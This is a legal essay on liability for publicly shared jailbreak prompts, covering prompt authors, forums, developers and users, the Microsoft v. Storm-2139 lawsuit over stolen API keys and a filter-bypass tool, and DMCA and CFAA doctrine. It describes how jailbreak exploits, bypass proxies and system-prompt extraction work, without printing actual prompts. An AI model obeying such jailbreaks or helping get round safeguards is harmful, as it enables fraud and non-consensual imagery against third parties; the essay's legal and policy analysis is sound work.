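# Who Is Liable When Publicly Shared Prompts Defeat AI Safeguards

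## Shared jailbreak prompts and the parties who may be liable

A jailbreak prompt is text that a person types into an AI system to make it produce output that its developer meant to block. People began posting such prompts online as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone who finds one can copy it. Much of this copying is harmless, but some of it leads to fraud or a sexual image of a real person, and the victim or a prosecutor must then decide whom to pursue. The obvious choice is the user who typed the prompt. The other candidates are the prompt author, who wrote or first published the text; the host, the website or service where the author posted it; and the developer, the company that made the AI model and offers it to the public. The relevant law is spread across hacking statutes, rules on negligence and defective products, legal protections for online services, and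 a few new statutes about AI.

### Safeguards and the prompts that defeat them

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from producing prohibited output. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never acquires the harmful ability, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, suggests that developers may need to layer these measures because each fails some of the time. The review also finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Because this happens to every developer, a claimant will need to prove more than that a prompt got through to show carelessness.

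The developer decides what counts as prohibited. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) define jailbreak prompts as those that elicit content violating the developer's usage policy. They tested such prompts on subjects forbidden by OpenAI's policy at the time, which ranged from malware and fraud to legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. Much of this content is lawful to write and read, so a user can defeat a safeguard without committing a crime.

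*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into an exploit, which gets past the safeguard, and a payload, which is the harmful request. The prompts that circulate are mostly general-purpose exploits, to which each user adds a payload. This technical division is close to a legal one, since the prompt's author supplies a way past the safeguard and someone else, probably a stranger, decides what to use it for.

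### From the collections of 2023 to the communities of 2025

Hobbyists wrote the early jailbreak prompts, and several of them worked in the open. *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (Washington Post, 2023) describes a 22-year-old college student who used a prompt nicknamed "DAN" to get answers that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to give. A screenshot of the result appeared on a Reddit forum. Another student, Alex Albert of the University of Washington, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where he collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere and added his own. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that visitors could contribute prompts and vote them up or down according to how well they worked.

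An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept entering prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering paying people to find weak spots. A prompt author from that period could fairly say that OpenAI had welcomed the probing. It is harder to say that OpenAI had welcomed publishing the prompts to everyone, and most of the legal trouble comes from publication.

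Shen and colleagues identified 1,405 jailbreak prompts, from 803 user accounts, among 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Nearly four in five of those accounts shared jailbreak prompts only once, but 28 kept refining and reposting them for more than 100 days. The busiest circulated 36 prompts on three servers of the chat service Discord. Prompts tended to appear first on Reddit or Discord and reach dedicated websites about 23 days later, though from September 2023 the websites supplied roughly three quarters of the total. Some people on Discord asked others not to repost prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Such messages would help a prosecutor because they show what the sender knew, and people who post only once leave much less evidence of that kind.

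The audience then grew quickly. Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues collected their data. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) put the number at about 141,000, and it had passed 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit banned the forum (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Published prompts can keep working for months. Fire and colleagues found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier.

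Most shared jailbreak prompts don't work. *PromptTrend* (2025), which tracked where prompts first appeared and then tested them, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers also fix vulnerabilities. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. A claimant therefore has to show that the specific prompt worked on the specific system on the day in question, and developers' logs will often be the only good evidence.

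A court also cannot infer much from the fact that someone used a jailbreak prompt. In the survey behind *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), entertainment, curiosity about the system's limits and the wish for specific information were each a motive for 13% to 14% of participants. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who use such techniques on social media to expose chatbot-run accounts that pose as human.

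### An author, a forum, a developer and a user

In a hypothetical case, an author posts a jailbreak prompt on a public forum in March, with a note that it bypasses a popular image generator's rules against nudity. The forum displays the post, and members vote it up. In April a researcher reports the prompt to the developer, which sends an automatic acknowledgement and changes nothing. In June a user copies the prompt, adds a photograph of a woman he used to work with, and uses the generator to make intimate images of her. She has never used the generator or visited the forum.

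| Party | What it did | What it knew | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt author | Wrote the prompt and published it | That the prompt defeats the safeguard on nudity; nothing about this user or this woman | The prompt's spread, by reporting it privately to the developer |
| Host (the forum) | Displayed the post and ranked it by votes | That members trade such prompts; nobody had complained about this one | Further copying from its own pages, by removing the post |
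| Developer | Built and ran the generator; left the report without a real answer | From April, that this prompt worked | These images, if it had blocked the prompt before June |
| User | Copied the prompt, added the photograph, made the images | Whom the images showed, and that she had not agreed | All of the harm |

The developer's silence is realistic. When Fire and colleagues reported their findings to several leading developers, some never replied and others said their programmes that pay for reports of flaws did not cover the problem.

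Whether two months is a long time depends on the repair. Piet and colleagues explain that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so the safety training in a deployed model often lags months or more behind the newest attacks. A separate filter is much quicker to change. They retrained their own filter every week, and it missed 0.3% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 4% without the retraining, while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. A developer's lawyer could dispute these numbers, because the study used text chatbots and data from 2023 and assumed that attackers do not adapt to the filter. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the developer could have done nothing before June.

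It also matters that the developer in the example runs the generator on its own servers. If it had released the model for download, it could not have recalled the copies or forced anyone to install a fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies a downloadable model for harmful purposes.

Every party except the user will say that he would have found another way, and they have some evidence. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined 3,683 Reddit posts that mention commercial "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. About two thirds of the users who mentioned an app had also shared a referral link to one. But the existence of other tools is only weak evidence of what this man would have done if the generator had refused him, and a court would probably want more direct evidence.

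### The legal ideas

The state prosecutes and punishes crimes, and must prove them to a very high standard. In a civil claim, the injured person usually seeks money and must show only that her account is more likely true than not. One act can lead to both. In the example, a prosecutor would focus first on the user. The woman might also pursue others, since the user may be anonymous or have no money. Similarly, Matt Henshon, who chairs the American Bar Association's committee on AI and robotics, says in Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* that people harmed by a faulty product someone made with AI would likely sue the user, the user's company and the AI company together.

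Her most natural claim against the developer is negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The report in April helps her show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Showing that it owed her that care is harder because she was never its customer, and she must persuade a court that it owed care to strangers whom its users might depict.

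Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. In some cases it is strict, meaning that the claimant need not prove carelessness. The claimant would have to show that an AI system is a product and that a safeguard is defective if a well-known prompt can defeat it. The developer would reply that the user broke its rules. The claimant would answer that the misuse was foreseeable, because a maker can be liable for use against its instructions if it should have expected that use. Lawyers disagree about how much product liability would help claimants. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under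 current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

To prove causation in either claim, the woman must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are linked closely enough for the law to recognise. The prompt author and the developer both have a strong argument that the user's decision to make the images was a superseding cause, meaning a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as breaking the link between an earlier fault and the harm. Her best answer to the developer is that it installed the safeguard because people would try to make such images. Courts are less willing to excuse a careless party because of a later wrong that the precaution was meant to prevent. The author installed no precaution, so her case against him would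 have to rely on what his own note about nudity invited users to do.

If more than one party is liable, comparative fault divides the damages according to each party's share of the blame. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the user, 20% to the developer and 10% to the prompt's author. If each pays only its own share, they owe $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Some jurisdictions let the claimant collect the whole sum from any one of them, which may make suing the developer worthwhile when the user has no money. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

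A person can also be liable for helping someone else commit a wrong. The rules differ between criminal and civil law and between countries, but the helper must generally have known about the wrong and given real assistance, and criminal law often requires that he meant to help. The prompt's author knew what his prompt could do but did not know that this user existed. The text he posted with the prompt could therefore matter as much as the prompt itself. Suggesting that readers try it on an ex-girlfriend could suggest that he meant to help them do harm, while noting that the developer had already received a report could suggest that he did not.

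Immunity protects a party from a claim that might otherwise succeed. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) contrasts the phone company, which is not liable for the words it carries, with the newspaper, which is liable for what it chooses to print. In the United States, a federal statute known as Section 230 shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. The forum would rely on it because someone else wrote the prompt. The developer has a weaker case for immunity because its own system drew the images. Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because it considered them the company's own expression. The court was not applying Section 230 and the case did not involve jailbreak prompts, but an American claimant could use the same reasoning.

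### Running the prompt and using the output

The user in the example defeated a safeguard and made intimate images of a woman without her consent. The law treats these acts separately.

A user who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards is liable for the bypass, if at all, mainly to the developer. He has broken its terms of service, so it can close his account, and he may or may not have broken a hacking statute. This is true even if he asked for something harmless. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Any wrong Riedl did was complete when the chatbot answered, and no third party had reason to complain.

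His liability for the images is to the woman and to the public, and it hardly depends on the prompt. The images would injure her just as much if he had made them with ordinary editing software. Whether he publishes them may matter a great deal, however. The federal Take It Down Act, as Axios summarises it, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, so his liability under that statute depends on publication, regardless of the jailbreak.

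The same division also affects the other parties. The prompt author helped directly with the first act, but holding him responsible for the second, which produced the images, requires a further argument based on aiding or negligence. The developer can complain that the user broke into its system, but the woman can complain that the developer had known since April how he would do it.

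## Microsoft v. Storm-2139: suing the makers and sellers of bypass tools

A developer can also sue people who help others bypass its safeguards. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, alleging that they had used its AI service to make thousands of harmful images. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its alleged members wrote, supplied and used a tool for bypassing safeguards, so some of the law Microsoft relies on might also apply to a prompt author. But Microsoft says they had also stolen the keys to the service, and most of its claims depend on the theft.

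### Stolen keys and a public tool

Companies use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service to run OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers, and anyone who has the key can run up charges on the customer's account. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was making prohibited images with keys belonging to several customers, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how all the keys had been obtained. Its blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* attributes the access to customers' keys that were exposed in public places. Some customers may therefore have been careless, though that would not excuse anyone who used the keys.

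The group used two programs to turn the stolen keys into a service. De3u gave users a simple screen for requesting images. Anyone could download it from a public web page, and its source code was on GitHub. The other program, a reverse proxy, ran on a server between the user and Microsoft, forwarding requests that carried stolen keys and sending the images back. Microsoft also alleges that the group designed de3u to help users bypass the company's content filters.

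Those filters check the prompt and the result for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft normally keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. A victim who needs those records to prove which prompt produced an image has little time to ask for them.

### The people Microsoft sued and the people it left out

In its blog post, Microsoft sorts the group into creators (who wrote the tools), providers (who adapted and supplied them, often for payment) and users (who made the images). Its amended complaint names four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the de3u code and web page, and that the other three ran versions of the reverse proxy. The complaint does not rely on the distinction between creators and providers. It treats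 everyone who made or supplied the tools as a provider of infrastructure and brings much the same claims against them.

Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois whom it had linked to the reverse proxy, to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case at the same time. It kept the right to sue again. The blog post mentions another suspect, in Florida, whose name Microsoft also withheld to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It is less clear whether an alleged member in Austria, "Doe 3", is a defendant. Microsoft accuses this person in several claims, but the list of defendants on the front page runs from Doe 4 to Doe 10.

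Does 4 to 10 are users. Microsoft accuses four of them of making intimate images of celebrities without consent. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, accessed the service without authorization but do not seem to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft sued them anyway because it considers the unauthorized access itself a legal wrong. Nobody shown in the images is a party to the case. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them further.

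Most of the defendants were abroad, so Microsoft also had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. It pointed out that the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, whose registries are in Virginia, and copied images to an Amazon server there. The argument about web addresses would let Virginia's courts hear cases involving a very large part of the internet. Perhaps for that reason, Microsoft also cited, as a fallback, a federal rule that lets a court count a foreigner's dealings with the United States as a whole. A foreign prompt author who only posts text on an American forum has fewer dealings with the country than someone who runs servers there.

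### The seven claims

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Whom it accuses | What remains without stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entering its computers without authorisation | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Only a dispute about what an account holder may do |
| Copyright: circumvention | Getting round controls on access to its software | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | The allegation about evading filters |
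| Copyright: trafficking | Supplying tools designed for circumvention | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Yuen, Doe 3 | The same allegation, applied to suppliers |
| Trademark | Making or distributing harmful images labelled with its name | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–7 | All of it, but the claim is weak |
| Racketeering | Running an enterprise through fraud | The alleged suppliers and Does 4–7 | Almost nothing |
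| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with its computers | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Little, for a paying customer |
| Tortious interference | Disrupting its contracts with customers | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Almost nothing |

The CFAA claim is the most straightforward. Microsoft must show that the defendants intentionally entered its computers without authorisation and caused damage and at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Microsoft says that its staff and outside lawyers spent months investigating, and that the services the group took were alone worth more than $5,000. The claim depends entirely on the keys. Microsoft argues that its computers were closed to anyone who did not log in as a customer, and it does not mention the filters in this count. Lawyers disagree about what "authorization" means when someone logs in with his own account and then breaks the rules,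 but a person using a stolen key has no authorisation on any reading.

Microsoft does not bring this claim against Yuen. It links him to a version of the reverse proxy built for Google's cloud service and does not accuse him of entering Microsoft's computers. It does accuse him of supplying circumvention tools, so on Microsoft's theory a supplier can be liable to a company whose systems he never entered.

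Microsoft's trademark claim doesn't depend on theft. Its service attaches a hidden label containing Microsoft's trademark to each image, and Microsoft argues that people who see the label on an obscene image may think the company approved of it. But Microsoft attached the label itself, and the label was accurate because Microsoft's service did make the image. Microsoft also alleges that the group's software could remove the label, but an image without the label can't confuse anyone about who made it.

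The racketeering claim relies on a statute that Congress wrote against organised crime, which awards triple damages to a successful claimant. Microsoft has to prove a pattern of particular crimes, and it chose wire fraud and access device fraud, both committed with the stolen keys. It lists "prompt engineering" among users' contributions to the enterprise. That would worry someone who wrote jailbreak prompts for a group he knew was running on stolen accounts, but it should not worry a stranger whose public prompt the group copied, since he never agreed to take part or joined the group.

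The last two claims come from Virginia's common law. Trespass to chattels means interfering with another person's movable property, in this case by using and burdening Microsoft's computers. Tortious interference means deliberately disrupting someone else's contract, and Microsoft says the group did so by using up balances that Microsoft's customers had paid for. A user who types a jailbreak prompt into his own paid account uses up only his own balance.

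Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract, presumably because the defendants had gained access under other people's contracts. Breach of contract would be the obvious claim against an ordinary user. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in its products, and using a jailbreak prompt fits those words quite well. The claim would not help against a prompt author who had never opened an account.

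### Section 1201 and the filter software

Only the two copyright claims might matter to a prompt author. They rest on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, when it feared that perfect digital copies would make piracy easy. The section bans circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the definitions. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily have to apply some information (such as a password), process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

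A separate ban covers trafficking, which includes making a circumvention tool, offering it to the public or providing it to someone. It applies to tools primarily designed for circumvention, among others. Microsoft did not invoke a similar ban on tools that defeat copy controls. Supplying a tool and using it to circumvent are separate violations, so a person can be liable for either one alone. A federal court applied this distinction in a case about copying Reddit posts from Google's search results, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi, which supplied the scraping tool, had to answer a trafficking claim, and the AI company Perplexity, which used it, had to answer a circumvention claim.

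These rules apply only if the access control protects a copyrighted work. Microsoft says the work is its own software, including the programs that filter prompts and images. It describes the filters as creative models that reflect "a multitude of nuanced artistic and safety considerations." Microsoft mainly identifies its system of API keys as the access control. In a single sentence, it adds that the defendants also circumvented the normal operation of the filters and so gained access to parts of its software otherwise closed to them.

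That sentence is the part of the case closest to jailbreak prompts, but its claim is hard to support. Even a refused prompt has already run through the filter software, so getting past the filter gives the user no more of that software than a refusal would. Microsoft would have to point to another of its programs that runs only when a prompt succeeds, and it doesn't identify one. The user does gain a picture, but Microsoft doesn't claim copyright in it.

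Even the argument about keys is open to challenge. The US Copyright Office agrees that a system of API keys is an access control, but notes that most district courts don't treat the use of a valid credential as circumvention, even when the person has no right to use it. In a 2004 case, the defendant had entered a password that the claimant had issued to someone else, and the court held that this was not circumvention because the password had been entered in the usual way. The keys in Microsoft's case were also genuine. Microsoft's best reply is that the group did more than enter them. It says the group's software also manipulated requests so that images went to an address the group chose instead of the customer's. Another court's distinction between deception and the use of a defendant's own technology may also help Microsoft, because a purpose-built proxy looks more like technology.

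### The damages

Section 1201 appeals to claimants partly because they can seek statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act without proving their losses. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts of circumvention and at least 2,500 acts of trafficking, and asks for between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each claim. If a court allowed both claims in full, the total would be between $1 million and $12.5 million.

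Microsoft does not explain where the number 2,500 comes from, or why it fits both claims even though one act of supplying a tool can lead to thousands of uses. The method of counting would matter a great deal to a prompt author, if the trafficking ban applied to him at all. He would owe at most $2,500 if a court treated one public post as one act, which is hardly worth a lawsuit, but he could be financially ruined if it counted every download or copy.

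### A public prompt and no stolen key

No court appears to have decided whether section 1201 applies to someone who posts a jailbreak prompt as plain text and has never held a stolen key. The most detailed official answer came in response to a request by researchers who wanted to be sure that the section did not apply to them.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the US Copyright Office's advice, can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters widened the request to cover research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. They feared that testing safeguards without permission might break the law, and their evidence included Shen and colleagues' study of shared jailbreak prompts. The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption in October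 2024. The Librarian followed the Office's recommendations in full, according to its *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The researchers did not get their exemption, but the Office's reasoning favoured them. It concluded that these safeguards do not effectively control access to a work, because they let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts and require no code or key. It added that jailbreak prompts probably aren't circumvention anyway, since the system seems to process them like any other prompt, and that the user's real legal exposure is under the developer's terms of service. The Office also worried that an exemption would do harm by implying that people without one were breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which wants clearer legal protection for people who test AI systems, called this reasoning "actually good news."

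Under the Office's reading, the prompt author violates neither ban, because his prompt circumvents nothing, so publishing it does not supply a circumvention tool. A court could disagree, since the Office's view does not bind judges. The Office also relied on what it called a thin record and considered only AI systems that companies run as online services.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, accepted most of the Office's analysis but thought that some jailbreak prompts do circumvent an access control. Its example was a prompt that extracts the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives its model. This view makes some sense. Unlike a fake nude or a phishing email, a system prompt is an existing text, which copyright may protect and which the developer has trained the model to withhold. If courts adopted the distinction,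 a prompt author's position under section 1201 would depend on what the prompt retrieves, and prompts that expose developers' secrets would be riskier under that section than prompts that injure other people.

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, tried something close to this argument when it sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used malicious prompts to extract trade secrets, and it claimed hacking, breach of contract and a breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. OpenEvidence too alleged stolen credentials, so the case would not have tested the argument on its own, and it dropped the suit that October before any ruling on the argument. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), the medical company Doximity had bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence planned to press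 the same allegations in its existing case against Doximity.

Recent rulings on automated copying of websites support arguments on both sides. Barry Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 a New York federal judge held that OpenAI did not circumvent anything by ignoring a robots.txt file. Website owners use such a file to ask automated visitors to keep out, but it does not block them. A prompt author could argue that a trained refusal is nearly as weak, although a refusal does at least withhold the answer.

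The Reddit ruling is more useful to developers. Google's system blocks automated visitors but lets people see the same search results freely, so the defendants argued that it didn't control access. The court disagreed and compared the system to a door with facial recognition, which opens for residents but not for others. A developer could likewise describe its filter as a door that opens only for harmless prompts, which would partly answer the Copyright Office's point about how many prompts get through. But Google's system guarded text that people had already written, and the court found it plausible that copyright protected some of it. An image filter usually has no picture to guard until the model makes one. The Office's view seems better for ordinary jailbreak prompts, and the Reddit court decided only whether the claims were plausible enough to proceed.

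The Reddit court also did not decide whether circumvention counts only if it has some connection with copyright infringement, a question that divides the appeals courts. Where judges require that connection, a developer's claim would probably fail. For example, the man described earlier who made intimate images of a former colleague did not copy the developer's software.

If a court held that a jailbreak prompt circumvents an access control, the prompt's author would be in a worse position than the people who use it, because publishing it could count as trafficking. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine's website from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The exemptions that the Librarian of Congress grants every three years might one day allow a researcher to run a jailbreak prompt, but they could not allow him to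 share it, because the Librarian has no power to lift the trafficking ban.

Section 1201 would do little for the woman in the images. The Reddit court took a broad view of who may sue, holding that a claimant need not own the copyright if its interests are arguably among those the statute protects. But her interests are in her privacy and reputation, which have nothing to do with access to the developer's code. If a developer sued and won, it would also keep any money awarded.

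### The seizure and the state of the case in late 2026

Early in the case, the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists a report of the seizure on January 10, 2025, when the court papers became public. By then Microsoft had cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and it says this stopped the group from using them after September 2024. The later lawsuit targeted the people and their equipment.

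The lawsuit also helped Microsoft identify the group's members. Microsoft says that its first filing let it gather more information about them, and that they reacted to the seizure by speculating about one another's identities. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to those lawyers blaming fellow members. Anyone who wants to sue an anonymous prompt author must also find out who that person is. Microsoft's experience suggests that suing first and naming people later can work, at least for a company with its own investigators.

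In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer suspects to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's running list of its operations, has entries up to June 2026 and records the seizure but no judgment or arrests. The list mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt involving other groups, so Microsoft would probably have reported similar news about this one. Law360's page shows no coverage after January 2025. Published reports as of late 2026 show an injunction and a seizure in the case, but no final judgment.

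If the defendants never appear, the case will probably end in a default judgment. The same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, granted one with a permanent injunction in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), after nobody objected to a magistrate judge's recommendation. In a default case, the judge generally accepts the claimant's account of the facts and hears no argument from the other side, so Microsoft could win all seven claims without anyone challenging its theory about the filters.

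## Account holders who paste in a public prompt: is it hacking?

Microsoft's hacking claim against Storm-2139 rests on stolen keys, but most people who use jailbreak prompts log in with their own accounts and paste in text from a forum. That probably isn't hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against breaking into computers, but the Supreme Court left room to argue otherwise. The equivalent British statute may leave more room.

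### What a prosecutor has to prove

The most important provision is section 1030(a)(2)(C), which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or "exceeds authorized access," and thereby obtains information from a protected computer (text from govinfo, the US government's document service). Berris (2023) explains in *Cybercrime and the Law* that courts treat any computer connected to the internet as "protected."

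An account holder has permission to use the system, so a prosecutor would have to show that the holder exceeded that permission. The statute defines this as using authorised access to obtain or alter "information in the computer" that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter." Before 2021, some appeals courts thought these words covered anyone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose, which could turn a breach of a website's rules into a federal crime. Others applied them only to people who obtained data they had no permission to access.

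The Supreme Court took the narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login to a database of licence plates, which his department allowed him to use only for police work. He searched it in return for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) describes the Court's example of two folders. A person who is allowed to open Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by taking its contents for a forbidden purpose, but he may violate it by taking something from Folder X, which is closed to him. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry."

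The dissenting judges would have asked whether Van Buren had a right to the information in the circumstances in which he took it. A jailbreaker would do badly under that test, because the developer lets him use the model only if he follows its policy. He does much better under the majority's test, which is whether he entered a part of the computer that was off limits to him.

A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum is five years if the user acted for commercial gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the user acted to further another crime or a civil wrong. The last condition might cover the man who made intimate images of his former colleague, but the prosecutor would first have to prove the hacking itself.

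### Kilovaty's argument

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, law professor Ido Kilovaty (2024) argues that deliberately evading an AI system's restrictions can violate the CFAA. He uses "prompt injection" to mean any prompt engineered to evade content limits, so his argument covers jailbreak prompts. Under his reading of *Van Buren*, the test is whether code blocks the user from what they want. AI systems contain code that separates permitted from prohibited content, and in his view a user who knowingly gets past it has gone through a closed gate.

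He compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary input, such as a name, and the database carries them out. The attacker uses an input that the site offers to everyone, yet the law professor Orin Kerr, a leading authority on the CFAA, considers such attacks unauthorised and illegal. The comparison rebuts the defence that the user only typed words into the box provided. It fits the output less well, because SQL injection can expose records that the database already holds and the attacker has no right to see, whereas the fake image of the woman did not exist until the user asked for it.

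Kilovaty replies that it makes little difference whether the system stored the information or generated it on the spot. This is a reasonable reading of "obtains information," which courts interpret broadly. But an account holder's conduct must also meet the definition of exceeding access, which refers to information "in the computer." A prosecutor could argue that the finished image was briefly in the developer's computer before it reached the user, or that the model's training had already put the ingredients there. Both arguments stretch the statute's wording, and American courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

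Intent would be easier to prove. Kilovaty accepts that an ordinary user may get past a safeguard by accident, but the wording of some prompts shows that their only purpose is to get past one. Someone who copied a prompt from a post advertising it as a bypass could hardly claim not to know what it was for.

The argument needs some limit, because if getting past a safeguard were enough, Mark Riedl's request for a basketball prediction, described earlier, would be a federal crime. Kilovaty wants prosecutors to focus on dangerous output such as malicious code, and suggests that courts might need a new approach to authorisation that considers the user's state of mind and the content produced. But section 1030(a)(2)(C) does not distinguish between a basketball prediction and malware. Kilovaty also worries that the line between misdemeanours and felonies depends on the information's value, not its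 danger. The provision about furthering another crime or civil wrong partly addresses that worry, but it affects only the punishment and cannot make lawful access unlawful.

In a later article, *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) says that the attacker gains access to portions of the AI beyond what its developers authorised. This fits an account holder better than his earlier description, access without authorisation. The main difficulty is then identifying those portions.

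### What did the user get into?

A jailbreak prompt goes through the same text box and the same model as a request for a recipe, and the answer comes back the same way. The user already had permission to do all of this. If the safeguard is a trained refusal, there may be no gate. A trained refusal is a tendency in the model's answers, rather than a hard-coded restriction as Kilovaty describes it, and the model doesn't check whether the user has the right to a different answer. A separate filter is a better candidate for a gate because it is a distinct program that can stop a request. However, it examines the request rather than the person, so it will let the same person through with a different question.

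In 2013, a federal court in Nevada considered a somewhat similar case, in which two men had exploited a bug in a video poker machine to win several hundred thousand dollars. The casino had not meant to pay them, but the court concluded that they had not exceeded their authorised access. The decision came before *Van Buren*, and the machine had no safeguard designed to detect and block what they were doing. Still, it suggests that getting an unintended result from a machine one is allowed to use does not by itself exceed authorised access.

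In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr separated real barriers, which a person may not bypass, from "speed bumps," which only slow people down. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, says that the difference depends partly on technology and partly on shared views about what invades someone else's private space. He favours a test based on authentication, which checks who the user is, for example with a password. A footnote in *Van Buren* gives this some support by noting that the CFAA also bans trafficking in passwords, which suggests that Congress was thinking of credentials.

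Kilovaty takes the speed-bump objection seriously but treats it largely as a question of how good a safeguard has to be before it counts as a barrier. That seems the wrong question, because everyone understands that even a weak four-letter password marks a space as closed. A user who gets a refusal from a chatbot learns that the company doesn't want to supply this answer, but he may reasonably think that rephrasing the request is part of using the product. OpenAI's early encouragement of people who tested its limits would help him show that many others thought so too. He would win easily on Kerr's preferred test, since he passed the only identity check when he logged in.

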